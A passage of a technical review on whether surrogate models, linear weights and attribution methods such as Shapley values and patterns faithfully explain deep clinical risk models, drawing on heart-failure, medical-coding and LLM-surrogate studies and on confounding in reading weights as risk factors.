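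Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail decisions, and found that the strength of several effects depended on the choice of weighting. Applying their method to the heart-failure student would first require approximating the LSTM with tables or trees. Pairs of events alone would need 1.8 million tables.

### Penalising overlap between the two scores

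Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss equal to the average absolute correlation between a model's parts, multiplied by a chosen strength. On the California house-price data, this reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the prediction error from 0.59 to 0.66.

The heart-failure student has only two scores, so the penalty would contain one correlation, which is far too little to determine 1,898 weights. In the diuretic example, weights of 0.62 and 0.82 make the two scores uncorrelated, but so do 0.93 and 0, or 0 and 1.05. Orthogonalisation is stricter because it makes the network's output uncorrelated with each event separately.

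Even in the models it was designed for, the penalty tends to select one of two correlated inputs. When Siems and colleagues made the inputs identical, which one it selected was arbitrary. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, add that parts of a model can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other non-linearly. They recommend showing experts several well-fitting models rather than one.

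### Fitting the linear part first

The simplest rule is to fit the linear part alone, freeze it, and train the network on what remains. With least squares, this gives the same weights as orthogonalising a student that predicts perfectly. With a logistic loss, the weights would differ somewhat. If the network were trained first and learned everything, the linear part would have nothing left to fit and its weights would all be zero.

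Freezing the weights makes them reproducible, but the network can still learn single-event effects that the first stage missed. Lengerich and colleagues saw this with GA2M, a method that fits single-input effects before interactions. On intensive-care data, purification still substantially changed the estimated effect on the risk of death of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

The first stage for the heart-failure student would be a logistic regression on BEHRT's probabilities, preferably with age included. This regression would also provide the missing measure of how well a weighted sum predicts heart failure without the LSTM.

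## If the surrogate predicts like the deep model, does it use the same events?

A surrogate that predicts like the deep model does not necessarily use the same events. Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual patients, and even models that agree about every patient can rely on different events. Li and colleagues showed that their heart-failure student model was about as accurate as BEHRT. Reading its weights as a description of BEHRT would also require showing that the two models agree on individual patients and respond alike when a single event changes.

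### Accuracy and agreement

Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients develop heart failure. One model flags 40 of them, along with 40 patients who stay healthy. A second model flags the other 40 cases and a different 40 healthy patients. Each model finds half the cases, and half of its flags are correct, but the two models flag none of the same patients.

Two models with an AUROC of 0.94 can still disagree a lot. If their scores followed normal distributions and their errors were unrelated, the scores would have a correlation of only about 0.27 in a population where 8.3% develop heart failure. The student and BEHRT probably agree much more closely than this, because models trained on the same records make similar errors, but their AUROCs don't show how closely.

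We know the two models' predictions differ somewhat because the student, which trained partly on the true outcomes, had slightly better calibration and AUPRC. Li and colleagues compared individual predictions for only four patients, although they had both models' predictions for all 236,586 people in the validation set. They could easily have calculated the correlation between the two models' predictions across that set.

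Other work on distillation confirms that a student that agrees more with its teacher is not necessarily more accurate. In one experiment in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), the teacher and student were image classifiers of the same design. Adding artificial images to the student's training data made it agree more with the teacher but lowered its accuracy on test images. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well language models matched their teachers and how well they performed.

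In *Faithful to What?* (2025), by contrast, some linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's output but predicted the real outcome worse than the network did. A few also predicted it worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. High fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that a surrogate has captured what makes the network accurate.

### Linear copies of three clinical networks

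*Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2022) is the clearest clinical test of a purely linear student. The study used 47,724 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Its three teachers were neural networks that predict which diagnosis and procedure codes belong to a summary. DR-CAML and HAN choose from 8,922 codes, and TransICD chooses from the 50 most common.

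The researchers trained a separate student for each code. Each student was a linear regression with about 50,000 weights that took the words in the summary as input, ignoring their order. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, not the true codes, so this is a cleaner test of imitation than the heart-failure study. For comparison, the researchers also trained a logistic regression on the true codes, without a teacher.

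The table shows how well the DR-CAML student and the logistic regression agreed with DR-CAML on new summaries.

| Measure | What it compares | Student | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro AUC | Whether summaries that DR-CAML gives a code rank above the others, averaged over codes | 0.980 | 0.734 |
| Spearman correlation | The order of the predictions | 0.794 | 0.036 |
| Pearson correlation | The predictions themselves | 0.498 | −0.195 |
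| Micro F1 | Yes-or-no decisions, with all codes pooled | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Macro F1 | Yes-or-no decisions, averaged over codes | 0.052 | 0.012 |

The student is a nearly perfect copy of its teacher by AUC but hardly resembles it by macro F1. F1 combines the proportion of the student's codes that the teacher also assigned with the proportion of the teacher's codes that the student found. Suppose DR-CAML gives ten of 1,000 summaries a probability of 0.9 for some code and the rest 0.01, while the student gives the same ten 0.3 and the rest 0.001. The student ranks all ten above the others, so its AUC is 1. But none of its probabilities reaches 0.5, the threshold the researchers used, so it never assigns the code and its F1 is 0. With a threshold of 0.2, its F1 would be 1.

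The gap between the two correlations may arise because the students were trained to match the logarithm of the teacher's probability. On that scale, confusing 0.0001 with 0.001 is as large an error as confusing 0.1 with 1. This favours ranking the many unlikely codes well over predicting the few likely ones accurately, and the likely ones matter most for Pearson and F1. With a Pearson correlation of 0.498, a linear function of the student's output accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in DR-CAML's predictions.

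On some measures, the logistic regression matched the other two teachers more closely than their students did, although it was not trained to imitate either teacher. Its micro F1 for agreement with HAN was 0.511, compared with 0.454 for HAN's student. Its Pearson correlation with TransICD was 0.662, compared with 0.539 for TransICD's student.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues conclude that their students are quite faithful, which is fair for ranking but too generous for the probabilities. It would be most useful to compare a linear surrogate with its risk model on the log-odds scale, where the weights add up, and to report results separately for patients at moderate or high risk. Most patients in the heart-failure data have a low risk that is easy to predict, so a high AUC for agreement with BEHRT would be weak evidence that the surrogate is faithful.

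Their results also show that comparing models on a single measure of accuracy can be misleading. Measured against the true codes, the DR-CAML student had a micro F1 of 0.326, far below DR-CAML's 0.536, even though their macro AUCs were nearly equal (0.901 for the student and 0.906 for DR-CAML).

They recommend checking that the student and teacher agree on an important prediction before using the student to explain it. This catches cases where the student is plainly wrong about the teacher, but it doesn't show whether the two models relied on the same words.

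### Explanations that look right

Wood-Doughty and colleagues also tested whether the students' explanations were plausible, meaning they would make sense to a clinician. Each explanation was a 14-word passage from the summary, centred on the four words with the highest average weight. In an earlier study, a clinician had rated such passages from other models, but the surviving data didn't record which model produced each passage. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the clinician's ratings of passages from 99 summaries and used it to rate the new passages.

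The classifier rated 52 of the DR-CAML student's 99 passages as informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML and 35 for the logistic regression. But it agreed with the clinician only 67% of the time. After allowing for that uncertainty, the 95% intervals were 34 to 54 for the student, 34 to 53 for DR-CAML and 31 to 49 for the logistic regression, so the test can't tell the three models apart.

For a foreign body in the airway, DR-CAML and its student selected almost the same words, about an examination that found a large plug of mucus. For a depressive disorder, DR-CAML's passage mentioned a suicide attempt and depression, while the student's mentioned an evaluation by psychiatry. Both are plausible, and the words probably occur together in many summaries. The student's lasso penalty may have contributed to the difference by keeping only one of several correlated words.

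Even a perfect plausibility score would not show that the student had found the words DR-CAML relies on, because a clinician can judge whether a passage supports a diagnosis but not whether it affected the network's output. The passages DR-CAML itself selects are also uncertain evidence, because they come from its attention weights. These weights determine how much each part of the text contributes to an internal summary, and researchers disagree about whether they explain predictions.

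### How two models can agree and use different events

Suppose a diagnosis and a drug always occur together. The deep model adds 0.8 to the log-odds for the diagnosis and nothing for the drug, while the surrogate does the reverse.

| Codes in the record | Teacher adds | Student adds | Does this occur in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Diagnosis only | 0.8 | 0 | No |
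| Drug only | 0 | 0.8 | No |

Every measure of agreement would be perfect on real patients, however many there were. The models differ only on records that break the correlation.

A weaker correlation makes the swap detectable in principle but still easy to miss. If each code occurs in a share $q$ of patients and their correlation is $r$, the share of patients with exactly one of them is

$$2q(1-q)(1-r)$$

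For $q$ = 1% and $r$ = 0.94, that is 0.12% of patients, or about 280 people in a validation set the size of the heart-failure study's. The teacher's and student's log-odds would differ by 0.8 for each of these people and be the same for everyone else. If the teacher's log-odds had a standard deviation of 2 across all patients, the student would still account for 99.98% of their variance. Comparing the two models on those 280 people alone would reveal the swap, but someone would first have to suspect this pair of events.

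*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement between models on a finite set of cases from equality over a whole domain of inputs. If two models gave the same prediction for every possible record, they would respond identically to any change in a record, so the same events would matter to both. A linear surrogate can't match BEHRT on every possible record because BEHRT isn't linear.

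A more practical approach is to test directly how each model responds to changes in its input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, defines three levels of agreement: predictions, attributions, and internal mechanisms. It measures attributions by removing one part of the input at a time and recording how much each model's log-odds change. Comparing internal mechanisms requires access to the inside of both models.

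For a linear surrogate of BEHRT, the second level is the relevant one. Removing a drug from a patient's record lowers a purely linear surrogate's log-odds by the drug's weight, and this amount is the same for every patient. Researchers could delete the same drug, including every repeat prescription, from BEHRT's input sequence and compare the change in its log-odds with that weight. Doing this for many patients would show whether the weight is about right on average and how much the drug's effect on BEHRT's prediction varies between patients. The third level isn't necessary, since a weighted sum and a transformer calculate their predictions differently.

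### Direct evidence from images

Experiments with images show that a student can copy a teacher's outputs and still learn to rely on something the teacher ignores. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) took networks already trained on ordinary photographs and distilled their ability to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. Before distillation, they pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some of the images. The digit always matched the species in the training images (0 for spoonbills, 1 for flamingos and so on) but was random in the test images.

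The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly. These students trained only to match the teacher's output probabilities. Guessing would give 20%.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student, no digits | Student, digits in half the images | Student, digits in all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 97–98 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | 98 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 |
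| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 |

The digits barely affected the teachers. The students relied on them because, in the training images, a digit predicted the teacher's output as well as the bird did and was probably easier to recognize.

Chormai and colleagues checked what each model relied on by dividing every image into 16 patches, replacing one patch at a time and recording the change in the output. They then correlated the teacher's patch scores with the student's. The correlation was lower for students trained with digits in every image, and in the worst case it was negative. Of the methods they tested this way, only SubDistill, which also makes the student's internal layers match the relevant parts of the teacher's, kept the correlation positive. SubDistill students were also more accurate, at 86%, 67% and 58% for the three pairs with digits in every image.

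A student can rely on different parts of an image than its teacher does, even when the images contain no artificial correlation. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) compared pixel-by-pixel explanations for students trained on unaltered bird photographs. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs was 90.8% accurate, not far below SubDistill's 93.6%, but its explanations matched the teacher's much less closely. The gap widened with only a quarter of the training images. In some pictures, only the SubDistill student's explanation focused on the bird's head and beak, as the teacher's did.

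These experiments show that the problem can happen, but not how common it is in medical records. Chormai and colleagues note that they tested only images and artificial correlations. With digits in every image, the correlation was perfect, whereas the highest Cramér's V in the heart-failure study was 0.94 and nearly all pairs of events were far below that. The students were also neural networks, which can rely on whichever feature is easiest to learn. A linear student with an L2 penalty would be more likely to divide the weight between two correlated codes than to put it all on the wrong one, but the LSTM in the heart-failure student has no such protection.

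The problem is also harder to notice in patient records. The bird teachers had learned from photographs without digits, and the students' mistake showed up as a drop in accuracy when the test images contained random digits. BEHRT and its student learned from the same patients, and the validation patients came from the same database, with the same prescribing habits. A student that relied on the wrong code would therefore be about as accurate on the validation patients as one that relied on the right code.

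### True to the model or true to the data

The drawback of breaking a correlation is that it creates records that no real patient has. Whether such records are acceptable is the main disagreement between those who prefer interventional Shapley values, which break the correlations between inputs, and those who prefer observational Shapley values, which keep them. Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational version "true to the data".

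For a linear model, the interventional credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the input's average. An input with a weight of zero gets no credit. To see how the observational version differs, suppose a model adds 0.8 times one standardized input and ignores a second, and the two have a correlation of 0.94. For a patient one standard deviation above average on both, the observational version gives the first input 0.42 and the second 0.38. The second input gets nearly half the credit because knowing its value helps predict the model's output.

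Chen and colleagues tested each version on a task that suited it. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending website to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the observational one, which sometimes led them to change an input that the model hardly used.

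The second task used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a lasso model, the observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it also credited genes that the lasso had dropped. The interventional ranking did about as well when the lasso was replaced with elastic net, which spreads weight among correlated inputs. This approach took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

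Explanations that are true to the model depend on unrealistic cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how breaking a correlation can force a model to extrapolate into regions with little or no training data. For example, BEHRT's response to psoriatic joint disease without the psoriasis code that usually accompanies it may be an accident of training that never affects a real prediction. Explanations that are true to the data cannot establish whether the model uses an input at all, but they can reveal some hidden dependence, such as when a lending model excludes a sensitive characteristic but still depends on it through correlated inputs.

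In the heart-failure study, Li and colleagues wanted both to interpret BEHRT and to find conditions associated with heart failure. A prior that spreads weight between two correlated codes makes it harder to tell from the student which of them BEHRT uses. The same spreading could help when listing conditions to investigate, much as elastic net did for the genes. Anyone reporting a list of weights should therefore say which purpose it serves.

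### Surrogates of language models

Some of the newest clinical surrogates are linear models of chatbots' medical predictions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, studied GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language models from 2023 and 2024. They invented 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors each, asked every model ten times for each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and fitted a linear regression to the answers.

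They drew each risk factor independently, so the inputs were almost uncorrelated and every VIF was close to 1. This removes the main problem with the heart-failure weights, because a factor that doesn't affect a language model's prediction can't gain weight through correlation with one that does. The three models' surrogates gave some factors different weights. The weight for waist-to-hip ratio was 0.43 for GPT-4, 3.95 for Claude and −0.31 for Gemini, though Gemini's was not clearly different from zero. These weights are for a one-unit change in the ratio, so a realistic difference of 0.1 would change the prediction by a tenth as much.

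In a second experiment, Han and colleagues asked the models to estimate how well patients' kidneys filter blood, given their age, sex, race and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An older formula, which medical societies have since abandoned, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. The surrogate's multiplier was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. Race was unrelated to the other inputs in the simulated data, so it couldn't have been a stand-in for any of them. These multipliers are therefore much stronger evidence about what a model uses than weights from real records would be.

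This design makes the simulated patients less realistic. Half of them have diabetes, but their long-term blood sugar is no higher on average than the other patients'. Han and colleagues also assume that the share of patients in each category shouldn't affect the weights, which is true only if the language model's answers involve no interactions between inputs.

They checked the cardiovascular surrogates mainly against real outcomes. Among 357,113 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, GPT-4's surrogate had a C-index of 0.736, about 0.01 higher than a standard American risk calculator. However, a surrogate can predict well without matching the model it imitates, and a perfect copy of an inaccurate language model would predict badly. Poor predictions therefore wouldn't show that the approximation had failed, contrary to the paper's argument.

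Han and colleagues do compare the surrogates with the language models for the kidney estimates. The averages were nearly the same, at 111.0 and 111.7 for GPT-4. This is a weak test, because a linear regression with a constant always reproduces the average of its training data, in this case on a logarithmic scale. The language models' individual estimates clustered around certain values, while the surrogates' were smooth. Han and colleagues regard the smoothness as an advantage, and it may be one for prediction, but it also means that the surrogates don't reproduce the pattern of the language models' estimates.

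### A surrogate for a health-record foundation model

In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a more flexible surrogate, a small transformer that kept the order and timing of events. The deep model was CLMBR-T-Base, which has 141 million parameters and was trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. It predicted whether hospital patients would stay at least seven days and whether they would need intensive care. The researchers then used Shapley values to find the events that mattered most to the surrogate. This avoids approximating the deep model with a weighted sum, but the explanation can still be wrong if the surrogate relies on different events from the deep model, or if the Shapley values misidentify the events the surrogate relies on.

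The reported scores make the surrogate's agreement with CLMBR-T-Base look better than it was. Huang and colleagues conclude from the two models' scores that the surrogate approximates CLMBR-T-Base well, but they seem to have scored CLMBR-T-Base against what happened to the patients and the surrogate against CLMBR-T-Base's predictions. One version of the intensive-care surrogate was 99.59% accurate without identifying any positive cases. If the positives were the 4.4% of patients who were actually transferred, its accuracy could not have exceeded 95.6%.

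The surrogate that Huang and colleagues used for their explanations had an accuracy of 99.38%, perfect precision and a recall of 25%. On a test set of about 487 records, those figures are consistent with finding one of four positive cases. Its AUROC of 0.82 would then depend on only four positive cases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the surrogate and the original model, and attribute it partly to long, noisy records and too little training data.

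They judged the explanations by the share of influential events that appeared on a list of clinically validated predictors, which was 31% for long stays and 27% for intensive care. The most frequent events were measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. Hospitals record these so often that they might make up a similar share of any sample of events, so the percentages mean little without that comparison. Nurses also tend to take these measurements together, which makes it hard to tell which one CLMBR-T-Base relies on.

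## Can the weights be read as risk factors?

A large weight alone doesn't make an event a risk factor. The event may not be associated with the illness, or it may be associated with the illness without causing it. These problems would remain even if the weights were perfectly stable and the surrogate matched BEHRT exactly. They matter because Li and colleagues put "risk factor identification" in the title of their study, and many readers will take a risk factor to be a cause.

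### A large weight with no association

Suppose one blood test measures a disease marker mixed with background noise, and a second test measures only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The disease depends only on the signal $s$, and the noise $d$ is independent of it. The second test, $x_2$, predicts nothing by itself, but subtracting it from the first leaves exactly $s$, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. An input like $x_2$, which is unrelated to the outcome but gets a weight because it cancels noise in another input, is called a suppressor variable.

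*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a marker for it whose normal level differs by sex. A model that also receives the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who saw the weight for sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the disease.

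The suppressor can even have the larger weight. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse two inputs whose noise has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, with the signal only in the first. The best weights have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

If $c$ is 0.8 and the noise in the first input has three times the standard deviation of the noise in the second, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the other weight.

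Diagnosis and drug codes can behave in the same way. Doctors prescribe some diuretics to relieve fluid retention and to prevent kidney stones. Suppose that of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have uncoded fluid retention, 200 have kidney stones, and the two conditions are independent. Everyone with either condition takes a diuretic, and nobody else does. The risk of heart failure is 50% with fluid retention and 5% without it, and kidney stones don't affect that risk.

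| Codes in the record | Patients | Share who develop heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8,820 | 5% |
| Diuretic only | 980 | 50% |
| Diuretic and kidney stones | 200 | 9.5% |

Heart failure affects 9.5% of people with kidney stones and 9.5% of people without them, but a logistic regression gives the diuretic a weight of 2.94 and kidney stones a weight of −2.25, which is an odds ratio of about 0.1 for stones. Stones seem to prevent heart failure because a patient who has them may be taking the diuretic for the stones instead. The two codes have a Cramér's V of only 0.39, so they would have passed the check in the heart-failure study. A larger sample would give the same weights.

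### What should count as important?

Switching to another popular explanation method often doesn't help. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the importance that various methods assign to a suppressor, and found that LIME, the usual form of Shapley values and integrated gradients all give it nonzero importance. The Oxford group later applied integrated gradients to its TRisk model.

The earlier benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues shows the effect in logistic regressions trained to separate two classes of small images, using 100 synthetic datasets of 1,000 images each. The signal was in the two left-hand corners and a strong noise pattern was in the two upper corners, so a good explanation would highlight only the left side. Raw weights, LIME and several other methods also highlighted the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class. When the signal was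 clearest, LIME's AUROC for telling relevant pixels from irrelevant ones was only about 0.6. The researchers say the effect is hard to estimate in real data, and they don't claim that suppressors are as troublesome there.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, attribute the failures of explanation methods to how researchers develop them. Researchers design an algorithm and treat its output as the definition of importance, which leaves no independent standard for checking the output. Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should first define what an explanation is for, then design and test a method for that purpose. For many purposes, including scientific discovery, they propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property. It requires that a method mark an input as important only if the input is associated with the outcome.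 Weights in a linear model also fail this requirement, because an input can have a nonzero weight without being associated with the outcome.

This requirement suits a search for risk factors, but not every question about a model. In the kidney-stone example, deleting the stones code would raise a patient's predicted risk from 9.5% to 50%. The model therefore uses the code, which someone checking it for errors would want to know. The requirement can also exclude inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose half of all people carry one gene, half carry another, and the two are independent. If an illness occurred only in people with exactly one of them, neither gene alone would be associated with it.

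### Turning weights into patterns

For linear models, there is a simple way to remove suppressors. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into a pattern, the covariance of each input with the model's output:

$$a = \Sigma w$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the blood-test example, if the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance $v$,

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 1+v & v \\ v & v \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

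The suppressor's value drops to zero regardless of the amount of noise. In the benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues, patterns identified the relevant pixels almost perfectly when the signal was clear.

For a yes-or-no event, the pattern is proportional to the difference in average output between patients with and without the event. In the kidney-stone example, the average predicted risk is 9.5% in both groups, so the pattern for stones is zero. If the output were log-odds instead of probability, the averages would be −2.25 with stones and −2.65 without, and the pattern for stones would be small and positive.

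Patterns also depend much less on how a surrogate divides weight between correlated inputs. Here are three divisions for two standardized inputs with a correlation of 0.94:

| Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 and 0.94 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.03 and 0.91 |

However, the pattern can't show which input the model uses. In the first row, the second input has zero weight but scores 0.94 because it is correlated with the first. An event that merely occurs alongside a cause will likewise score almost as high as the cause.

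The surrogate may add nothing to the pattern $\Sigma w$. Least squares gives $w = \Sigma^{-1}\text{Cov}(x, f)$, where $f$ is the deep model's output, so $\Sigma w = \text{Cov}(x, f)$. Researchers could calculate this covariance from BEHRT's predictions without training a surrogate. It measures each input's association with the output separately, as ridge weights come close to doing under a very strong penalty.

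A pattern can also hide a real effect. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses a classic example in which half the treated patients and half the untreated patients die. Women are more likely than men both to receive the treatment and to die, and within each sex, treated patients die less often. The treatment's pattern would be zero, while its weight in a model that includes sex would show the benefit. In the kidney-stone example, the pattern gives the right impression instead. Deciding which to trust requires knowing how the variables affect one another.

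Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by keeping only inputs that both influence the model and are associated with the outcome. Li and colleagues do something similar in their map of diseases, which combines the weight with the contextual ratio. But a suppressor with a ratio close to 1 could easily fall on the side of 1 that matches its weight.

### Patterns for single predictions

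The covariance formula assumes a linear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to deep models with a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a local linear surrogate, such as LIME, fitted around one case. It then looks at real training cases, giving more influence to those near that case, and scores each input by

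$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where $\tilde y$ is the local surrogate's output and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the scores stable.

They illustrate this with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and an outcome that depends only on whether the signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best model needs $x_3$ to remove the noise $d$ from the other two inputs, so local surrogates usually give $x_3$ a nonzero weight. But the local weights always satisfy $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$, and the covariance of $x_3$ with the surrogate's output is this sum times the variance of $d$, so the score of $x_3$ is zero.

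This proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which don't hold in a small neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is a narrow, round Gaussian, the inputs are almost uncorrelated within it, and the pattern becomes proportional to the original weights, including the suppressor's. Preserving the correlations requires a wider neighbourhood, which makes the explanation less local. The example also departs from the association property, because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is associated with the outcome by itself.

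Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images where the relevant pixels were known. PatternLocal was clearly the best method when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes moved against smooth, correlated noise, it beat the other explanation methods but was no better than simple edge detectors, which ignore the model.

Their second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The distances below measure how far an explanation is from the true lesions, where 0 is a perfect match. The last two columns cover only the parts of the image with an importance score above 0.9.

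| Method | Distance, whole image | Distance, top scores only | Importance outside the lesions, top scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |

Over the whole image, PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME and clearly worse than integrated gradients. It had the smallest distance when only the top scores counted, though most of the importance it assigned was still outside the lesions. Integrated gradients placed more importance inside the lesions on average, but its results varied very widely between images.

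The researchers also tuned each method's settings on images with known answers, which aren't available for medical records. PatternLocal needs enough real cases near the one it explains, but with 1,898 possible events, few patients have similar records.

### From association to cause

Even a genuine association may come from a confounder, a factor that affects both the event and the illness. Carrying a lighter is associated with lung cancer because smokers carry lighters, but taking the lighters away would not prevent cancer. A model can adjust for a confounder by including it as an input, but only if the data include it.

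Including more inputs creates a different problem. Medical papers often list all the weights from one model in their second table, and readers treat each weight as the effect of its own variable. Westreich and Greenland described this mistake in 2013, and it became known as the Table 2 fallacy. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model adjusts every variable for all the others, even though those others can be confounders for one variable and something different for another.

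Some of the other inputs may be mediators, steps through which a cause has its effect. Suppose high blood pressure directly adds 2 percentage points to the risk of heart failure. It also raises the chance of a heart attack by 10 points, and a heart attack adds 20 points to the risk of heart failure. The total effect of high blood pressure is then 4 points, and a doctor deciding whether to treat it would care about this total. In a linear model that includes heart attacks, the weight of high blood pressure is 2.

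An input can also be a collider, meaning that two other factors both lead to it. The diuretic in the kidney-stone example is one, because patients take it for either stones or fluid retention. Including it in the model makes stones look protective.

For these reasons, *Reflection on modern methods* notes that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, says the weights of adjustment variables are not worth reporting when the aim is to estimate one effect. A student that predicts 1,898 events uses the same inputs for all of them, including many consequences of each disease, such as later diagnoses and the drugs that treat it.

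Correlated codes make this worse. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* points out that when a model contains several measures of the same thing, no weight represents what they share. Angina, chronic ischaemic heart disease and nitrate prescriptions are all signs of narrowed coronary arteries. If each weight represents what its code adds while the other two stay fixed, none represents the narrowing itself.

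### Endometriosis, heavy periods and heart failure

Li and colleagues name four conditions with relatively strong negative associations: endometriosis, non-inflammatory disorders of the uterus, heavy and frequent periods with a regular cycle, and lesions of the plantar nerve in the foot. The first three occur almost exclusively in women, and plantar nerve lesions are more common in women than in men. Neither BEHRT nor the student received the patient's sex as an input, so these codes may have acted as proxies for it.

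Suppose that 4% of women and 6% of men of a certain age develop heart failure, and that endometriosis has no effect. In a group that is 63% female, as in the study, about 4.7% of people without endometriosis would develop heart failure, compared with 4% of those who have it. A model with no other information about sex would give endometriosis a weight of about −0.18. Such a weight could accurately describe BEHRT, which may well have used gynaecological codes to recognize women, but it wouldn't mean that endometriosis protects the heart.

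Age could have a similar effect. Follow-up in the study averaged 8.9 years, so a woman with a code for heavy periods was probably still menstruating fairly recently, whereas most people who develop heart failure are much older. Only the LSTM receives age, but nothing in the training keeps age's effect out of the linear weights.

The researchers did check ages. They plotted them for patients with each of the four conditions and found a wide range, with medians between 40 and 60. Because they had also stratified the analysis by age, they concluded that it should be valid. This is reasonable evidence that the results don't come from a few unusually young patients, but it leaves several gaps:

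- The stratification applies to the contextual ratio and not to the weights.
- The age bands start at 45 and use the age at first diagnosis, so they exclude anyone first diagnosed with endometriosis at 35.
- The first band covers ten years, from 45 to 55. Women with menstrual codes are likely to be at the younger end of it.
- The ratio compares patients who have a condition with men and women who don't. The plots show men and women without the condition separately, so the researchers had data on sex and could have compared women only with other women.

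Li and colleagues note that their result for menstruation fits the hypothesis of a clinical trial on the menstrual cycle and heart disease. In their discussion, they shorten the condition's name to "menstruation with regular cycle", but the code is for excessive bleeding, so the result can't show whether a regular cycle is protective.

### When treatment changes the association

Diuretics illustrate the reverse problem, in which the illness leads to the event. They were among the key events for both patients whose predictions Li and colleagues explained individually. The researchers note that doctors usually prescribe these drugs to people with symptoms of heart failure. Patients who developed heart failure were diagnosed within six months of the end of their record, so some of the prescriptions may have treated heart failure that nobody had yet recorded. The prescriptions are useful for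 prediction, but stopping the drug wouldn't lower the patient's risk and might be dangerous.

Effective treatment can also make a dangerous condition look protective. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Using the model to send them home could have killed some of them.

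Logistic regression learned the same pattern, as did a newer additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Accuracy tests can't reveal this kind of error if the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Doctors noticed it because they could read the model and knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia.

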